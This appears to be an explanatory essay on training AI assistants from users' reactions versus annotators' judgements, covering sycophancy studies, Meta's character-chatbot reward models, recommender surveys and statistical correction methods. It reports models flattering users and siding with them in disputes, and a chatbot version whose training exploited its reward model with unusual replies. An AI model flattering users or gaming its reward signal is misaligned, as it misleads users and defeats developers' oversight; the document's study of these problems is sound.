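The case for annotators is that they are detached. An annotator who reads about the brothers' quarrel was not part of it, so he doesn't need to hear that he behaved well. Written guidelines can also require him to check whether a reply considers the other brother's side, which he can do from the text alone. This rule would be useful because the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person.

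There is some indirect evidence that outsiders are stricter. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and found that 11 AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Their conclusion that the models were too agreeable also held when they used online crowdworkers' judgements as the standard. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, they defend using people with no stake in a dispute, arguing that users often treat an assistant as a neutral outsider. They concede that any single group is an imperfect standard. Outsiders can also be stricter without being right about what the writer would want on reflection, since the writer might still disagree with them a year later.

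Annotators can easily lose their detachment. The participants who only imagined being in a dispute had no stake in it, yet they also rated the flattering replies higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, compared with 0.46 among people who discussed their own quarrels. The disputes and replies differed, so these figures don't show that imagining a quarrel makes people more susceptible to flattery than having one. But they suggest that guidelines which tell annotators to judge as if they were the user may make them favour flattery as users do. OpenAI's question about which output an InstructGPT annotator would "rather receive" carries that risk. Asking instead which reply would help the man deal fairly with his brother might avoid it.

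The case against annotators is that they don't know what the user is trying to achieve or what happens next. The man may have apologised three times already, and an annotator following a guideline that favours reconciliation would still prefer the response that tells him to apologise again. The messages that Claude's users regretted may well have been fluent and tactful. An annotator could hardly have known that they didn't sound like the sender, or that one recipient would block the man who sent it.

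Written standards can also replace the user's values with the developer's. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant which does this risks disempowering people, however good its intentions, because people have to discover their values for themselves. A guideline could respect this by rewarding replies that help the man work out what he owes his brother. Annotators can see how a reply handles that question, so they would judge that instead of whether he should apologise, which they mostly can't tell.

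Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large groups of them. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed as the groups grew. So the reward model neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor selected against them. Reward models can be trained on several kinds of label, so this result isn't a test of annotators' preferences.

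None of these experiments compared annotators' verdicts with what the same users thought later, and agreement among annotators doesn't show what those users would think. A developer could make the comparison by having users choose between two answers, giving each user one at random to act on, and asking a month later which answer they would rather have had. Random assignment matters because people may defend whichever answer they used.

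Suppose 1,000 users take part, and 850 keep their first choice and 150 change their minds. Annotators, who judged the same pairs at the start, agree with 600 of the 850 users who kept their choice and with the new choices of 100 of the 150 who changed.

| Annotators' verdict on the user's first choice | Users | Later changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 650 | 50 (8%) |
| Disagreed | 350 | 100 (29%) |

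Users' first choices matched their later views 85% of the time, while annotators' verdicts matched them only 70%. But users were nearly four times as likely to change their minds when an annotator had disagreed with them, so the verdicts still provide information about regret that users' own choices don't.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The gap should be smallest where people find out quickly whether they got what they wanted. A programmer who runs a function and sees it fail can reconsider the answer immediately. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for disempowerment mainly in nontechnical areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. The gap grows where an answer is pleasant now but harmful later, or where it bears on the user's opinion of himself.

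The table's entries for users draw on experiments where there are any. The entries for annotators are inferred from what an annotator can know, and still need testing.

| Request | Gap for users' choices and ratings | Gap for annotators' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Code the user can run at once | Small | Small if annotators can run it too |
| Which of two films to watch | Probably small | Large, because they don't know the user's taste |
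| How long to keep scrolling | Large | They have little evidence either way |
| Political posts | Moderate, and survey answers favour the user's own side | Depends on the written standard |
| A claim the user can't check | Large if he never learns it is false | Small with expertise and time to check |
| Who was right in a quarrel | Large | Perhaps smaller, if they judge as outsiders |
| A message to send in the user's name | Large until he sees the result | Large |

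The size of a gap also depends on how often it recurs. A slightly worse political tweet does a reader almost no harm, but he may see thousands in a year. A single bad message can end a friendship, and neither a thumbs-up on the draft nor an annotator's approval of its wording would reveal that risk.

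## Combining the two sources

Users and annotators make different mistakes, so a developer can use each source to correct some of the other's. The developer can train separate reward models and weight their scores, train on one source and check the results against the other, or use a small trusted sample to correct a large cheap one. The developer still has to decide first what to optimise for, because combining two sources that both measure engagement can only help optimise for engagement.

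### Weighting separate reward models

Suppose a developer uses two reward models to score replies to the man whose café forecast leaves out the rent. One is trained on experts' judgements of accuracy and the other on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and approval a weight of 0.3.

| Reply | Accuracy score | Approval score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
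| Points out the missing rent | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Praises the plan | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

The praise wins although accuracy has more than twice the weight, because the approval scores are further apart than the accuracy scores. If the developer halved every approval score, the honest reply would win by 1.55 to 1.3. The weights therefore mean little until the developer puts the scores on comparable scales, for instance by dividing each kind of score by its usual spread. Even then, the developer has to try several weights on real users, as Meta did with love reactions.

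A weighted sum also lets a big gain on one measure offset a failure on another. Where that would be unacceptable, the developer can instead count approval only for replies that pass an accuracy check. The praise would then get no credit for being pleasant, provided the check detects the missing rent.

### Training on annotators and checking with users

Meta's character chatbots are the best-documented case of training on one source and checking with the other. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create characters and chat with them, mostly for company and entertainment. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024.

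The main reward came from annotators, who read the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. Some judged other people's conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves. Meta filtered out pairs according to how much the replies differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies highly just for being long or having many emojis.

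Users contributed the conversations that Meta trained on. In one A/B test, Meta compared two models with the same starting point, one trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The first had 10.6% more engagement depth, a measure of how much people used the chatbots. The annotators' rankings also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch.

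Users' reactions had a much smaller role. Meta trained models to predict five of them but used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and only to help select training examples. For each prompt, the system wrote several replies, scored them, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. Reinforcement learning then relied on the reward model trained on annotators' rankings.

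Meta ran seven-day A/B tests to check whether users responded as the annotators' rankings had predicted. It typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and compared it with another 10% that kept the old one. It measured how regularly people used the chatbots (engagement breadth) and how much active users used them (engagement depth).

### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning because Nie and colleagues found four biases that a model could exploit.

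Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on those reactions would learn to give a long answer immediately, even when it needed to ask a question first. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so the reward favoured flattery and farewells, as it had with love reactions.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. If, for example, 90% of reactions were positive in the former and 60% in the latter, a reward model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning which replies are good. Lastly, the reward models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. Someone who has been laughing for ten minutes may like the next reply whatever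 it contains.

Annotators rank replies written for the same point in the same conversation, so the kind of conversation, the user's mood and how close the conversation is to ending can't explain why they preferred one. A developer that wants to train on users' reactions could get a similar benefit by showing users two replies at randomly chosen points.

### Version 12

The table shows how engagement changed with each released version. It also gives the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, for users' conversations and for internal test conversations.

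| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

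Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, four of them by more than chance could easily explain. Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% in an A/B test.

Version 12 was the biggest improvement as scored by the reward model for users' conversations, with a win rate of 70.7%. But breadth didn't change, and depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards unusual replies, to which the reward model gave high but unreliable scores.

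The reward model behind the 70.7% was trained on annotators' rankings, so trusting users' reactions too much doesn't fully explain the problem. A reward model trained on either source can be exploited, and only the A/B test showed that users were less engaged.

Meta decided afterwards to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that the later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and produced the largest gain in breadth. A better warning sign may be the disagreement between the two reward models. Their win rates were 27 points apart for version 12 and no more than 11 points apart for any other version. Any threshold is a guess, though, because there was only one clear failure.

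In both sources, success meant engagement. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the A/B tests measured how much people chatted. Neither measured whether users, on reflection, thought they had benefited from the conversations. Engagement also didn't track general ability, since the share of basic programming problems the model solved fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

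### Adding predicted survey answers to a recommender

Developers of recommender systems start instead with plentiful data on users' behaviour and add a smaller amount of stated preference data to correct it.

YouTube said in a 2021 blog post that it began counting viewing time in 2012 because clicks alone were misleading, and that views immediately fell by 20%. Since people also regret some of what they watch, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime".

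Most viewers never answer YouTube's survey questions, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have rated each video. It keeps some answers out of training to check the predictions. A platform can then give the predicted answer a weight in its ranking score, as X does with a predicted like. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that the weights may vary by device, with time spent counting for more on a television and a like or dislike for more on a phone.

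Platforms typically show surveys to a random sample, so the heaviest users influence the answers less than they influence clicks, although people can still decline to answer.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would get actual ratings only about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, on average. Such predictions help over thousands of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to whether one person will like one video.

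Survey answers depend on how the question is worded, just as annotators' labels depend on how their guidelines are worded. Several participants said that people rarely choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale, which explains why one YouTube survey had options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial change to the ranking. The published result would then look like what users had asked for. A developer can guard against this by settling on the wording before it sees which posts the answers would demote.

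### Later results from Meta

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Meta has since published two results, both on video feeds.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model that used data on users' behaviour was 78% accurate at predicting whether they would return the next day, and adding their answers raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests hardly improved accuracy.

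They then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and no adjustment if it is between 0.38 and 0.76. Below 0.38, the penalty grows with the distance from that threshold, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a 95% interval from 0.004% to 0.056%.

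Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches the viewer's interests. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a good match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In an A/B test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

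These results show that surveys can improve a feed by the measures Meta chose. But the second test partly measured what the predictor had been trained to improve, and the question in the first study was judged by how well it predicted return visits. The man who watches videos until one in the morning could truthfully answer that he is very likely to come back. A survey brings a recommender closer to his reflective preference only if it asks about that preference, for example by asking him the next day whether he is glad he watched.

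Short tests can give misleading results even for engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of its quality scores, including those for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown. Meta's seven-day chatbot tests were too short to detect such a reversal.

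### Correcting many annotations with a few users' choices

Suppose a developer only needs to know which of two assistants its users prefer, and can collect thousands of judgements from annotators but only a few hundred from users. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) builds on an older technique from survey statistics to combine a large set of a model's predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. The annotators' labels can take the place of the predictions, with the users' judgements as the trusted measurements.

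Suppose annotators compare the answers of assistants A and B to 10,000 requests and prefer A's in 68% of them. On a separate random sample of 400 requests from the same traffic, both annotators and the users themselves choose. Annotators prefer A in 66% of these and users in 57%, so annotators overstate users' preference for A by nine points. The correction subtracts that error from the large sample's result:

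corrected share = 68% − (66% − 57%) = 59%

The uncertainty comes from both samples. Write 1 for a choice of A and 0 for a choice of B, and subtract the user's choice from the annotator's on each of the 400 pairs. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(variance of the differences/400 + variance of the annotators' choices/10,000)

The variance of the differences depends on how often annotators and users disagree, which can't be calculated from the percentages alone. Suppose they disagree on 84 pairs, with only the annotator choosing A in 60 and only the user choosing A in 24. The variance of the differences is 84/400 − 0.09² = 0.202, and the variance of the annotators' choices is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. The margin is 4.5 points, so the corrected estimate runs from 54.5% to 63.5%. Without the correction, the 10,000 labels would give a wrong estimate of 68% with a margin of only 0.9 points.

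If annotators and users disagree often, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the developer would do better with the 400 users' choices alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning weight λ:

estimate = 57% + λ × (68% − 66%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the large sample. The best value of λ is higher when annotators' choices follow users' choices more closely, and the developer can estimate it from the data.

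| Disagreements on the 400 pairs | Users' choices alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (10%) | 57% ± 4.9 | 59% ± 3.1 | 58.7% ± 2.9 |
| 84 (21%) | 57% ± 4.9 | 59% ± 4.5 | 58.2% ± 4.0 |
| 140 (35%) | 57% ± 4.9 | 59% ± 5.8 | 57.6% ± 4.7 |

In this example, the plain correction helps only if annotators and users disagree on fewer than about 24% of pairs. At 35% disagreement, even the tuned version gains very little, and the 10,000 annotations are worth about as much as 30 more users' choices, compared with about 700 at 10%. A developer should measure the disagreement on a small sample before it pays for the large one.

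The method depends on the 400 being a random sample of the same requests as the 10,000. Suppose annotators overstate A's lead by nine points on casual chat and by two on code, and requests are split evenly between the two. The right correction would be 5.5 points and the right answer 62.5%. But if most of the users who agreed to take part had asked for casual chat, the correction would be too large, and the margin of error wouldn't reflect the mistake. Sampling each kind of request separately would help.

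The correction also fixes only the average. The developer still doesn't know which of the annotators' 10,000 labels were wrong, so a reward model trained on them would learn their bias. For factual questions, the trusted sample should come from experts instead of users.

### Choosing sources by task

Platforms already combine the two sources differently depending on the task. YouTube regards clicks, viewing time and surveys as good guides for music and entertainment, but for news and information it lets paid evaluators and experts override these signals, because someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Meta made safety a condition of release, so chatbot versions had to pass automated checks and withstand deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies.

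The recommendations below are inferences from the evidence on each kind of request, and a developer should test them on its own users.

| Task | Main source | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Users' behaviour, with predicted survey answers | Ask a random sample the next day whether they were glad they watched | Only the user knows her taste, but a log can't separate enjoyment from habit |
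| Factual questions | Annotators with expertise, sources and time | Questions with known answers, and users' corrections once verified | Users often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong |
| Code | Automated tests, and the code programmers keep | Expert review for security and ease of maintenance | Programmers see quickly whether code runs, but hidden faults can survive both tests and use |
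| Personal advice | Annotators judging as outsiders, by a standard that considers everyone involved | Ask users a month later which of two answers they would rather have had | Immediate ratings reward flattery, while annotators don't know the user's situation |
| Safety | Trained annotators and experts applying a written standard, as a minimum rather than a weight | Attempts to provoke harmful answers, users' reports, and a count of wrongly refused requests | A user may want something that harms him or other people |
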